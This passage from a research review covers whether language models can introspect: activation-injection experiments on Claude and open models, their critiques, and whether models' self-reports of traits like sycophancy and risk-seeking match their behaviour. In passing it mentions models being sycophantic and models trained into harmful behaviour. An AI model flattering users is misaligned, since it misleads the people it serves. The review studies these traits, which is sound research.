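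The model may have stored something very simple, since the researchers could reproduce almost the whole effect by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal calculations. A pattern that favours "risk" might make a model choose gambles and also say "risk" when asked about itself, without the model examining its choices. Such an answer could still be a valid measure under Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity, because the tendency causes it. A useful control would be to ask the model about other agents. If it also described them as risk-seeking, its answer would not be specifically about itself.

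Other work suggests that a model's self-reports can change when its behaviour does. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes a study in which models that had become harmful through training rated themselves as more harmful, then lowered the rating after further training corrected them.

### Detecting a planted state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report what is currently happening inside them. As a network processes text, it computes sets of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when a user asked about dust and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this pattern to the model's activations in a new session makes the concept active even though nobody has mentioned dust. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that a researcher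 might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions. The prompt didn't reveal which trials had an injection, so the successes required internal information.

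Researchers disagree about what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a topic but didn't change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which passed a version of the original test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the researchers offered "a manipulated prompt" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. They may detect only that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with two large open models, which often detected an injection but then guessed at its content, with "apple" as the most common wrong guess.

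Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found some evidence that models also detect content. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reported only 0.3% of injections by default. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts was present, compared with about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect identification of nine equally common concepts.

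### Different kinds of self-knowledge

These results mostly don't conflict, because they concern different facts about a model. A planted concept is a passing state, like Ana's mood this morning. The second letter of the next answer is a property of a single response. Sycophancy is a tendency that is visible only across many conversations.

Blandfort and Pawar provide the best evidence that predicting a single answer and describing one's general behaviour are separate abilities. They trained models to predict their own single answers, as Binder's team had done. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on the main evaluations rose only from .18 to .19. They hypothesise that a network computes something about its next answer while processing the prompt, so training only has to connect that information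 to the report, whereas no single computation contains how often the model gives way across a hundred conversations.

People can learn such rates from memory, which models usually can't do. Ana remembers some of the thousands of conversations she has had. A language model normally starts each session with no memory of the others. A developer could give it a record of its behaviour to consult, but another model could read that record just as well.

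Betley's results may still fit this account, even though a liking for risk is also a tendency across situations. The training pushed the models toward risk in every situation, so a trace of that tendency could be present whenever they answered a question. A model's natural pattern of giving way more in some subjects than in others may leave no such trace.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations ignore a model's overall level of a trait, although personality traits are differences in level between individuals. A model that accurately reported being unusually sycophantic, but not in which subjects, would score zero. Their other figures suggest that the models' self-reports didn't reflect their own levels either. For sycophancy, the average of other models' self-reports was 8 points below a model's actual rate, and the model's own self-report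 was 9 points below.

A direct test would compare how models rank on self-reports with how they rank on behaviour. Contreras came close to this and found almost no relationship between models' self-reports and people's ratings of the models' replies.

### Where a self-description could come from

One possible source of a model's self-description is text about earlier systems. People have written a lot about how chatbots behave, so a network can learn what AI assistants are like before its developer turns it into one. If models draw on this text, they should describe themselves similarly even when they behave differently. Blandfort and Pawar found this pattern for demographic bias, where the smaller models' self-reports correlated at .74 with one another and at .35 with the models' own behaviour. Researchers could test this explanation more directly by training two copies of a model on documents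 that describe AI assistants differently. If the copies then described themselves differently but behaved alike, the documents would be the likely cause of the difference.

Post-training is another possible source, since developers train models on how to answer questions about themselves. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to say so, not because it inspected its own architecture. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* argues that a model that denies having experiences may be repeating a trained denial. If post-training is the source, a model's self-description should change when its developer rewrites the training answers, even if its behaviour stays the same. The flattering shift in first-person answers should also be weaker before post-training. A description learned this way can be accurate if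 the developer knows the model well, but later training could make it outdated.

The third possibility is that the model has access to its own states. If so, its report should change when the state changes, even if the visible text and its training on self-description stay the same. An outsider who reads the same text should also judge the state less accurately than the model does. Models failed this test when researchers asked about temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model that had written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and that another model could guess the setting from the text just as accurately.

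Researchers could test for this kind of access to a trait by training copies of one model to defer to users on different, randomly chosen topics, without describing the pattern to them. They could then ask each copy which topics it defers on. General knowledge of AI assistants would not help a copy answer, because the topics would be random.

Singh and colleagues describe a similar study of decisions, in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of the options. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy (correlations of about .5). A general description could not have supplied this knowledge of a model's own tendencies. The models may still have stored it during training, rather than observing their decisions as they made them.
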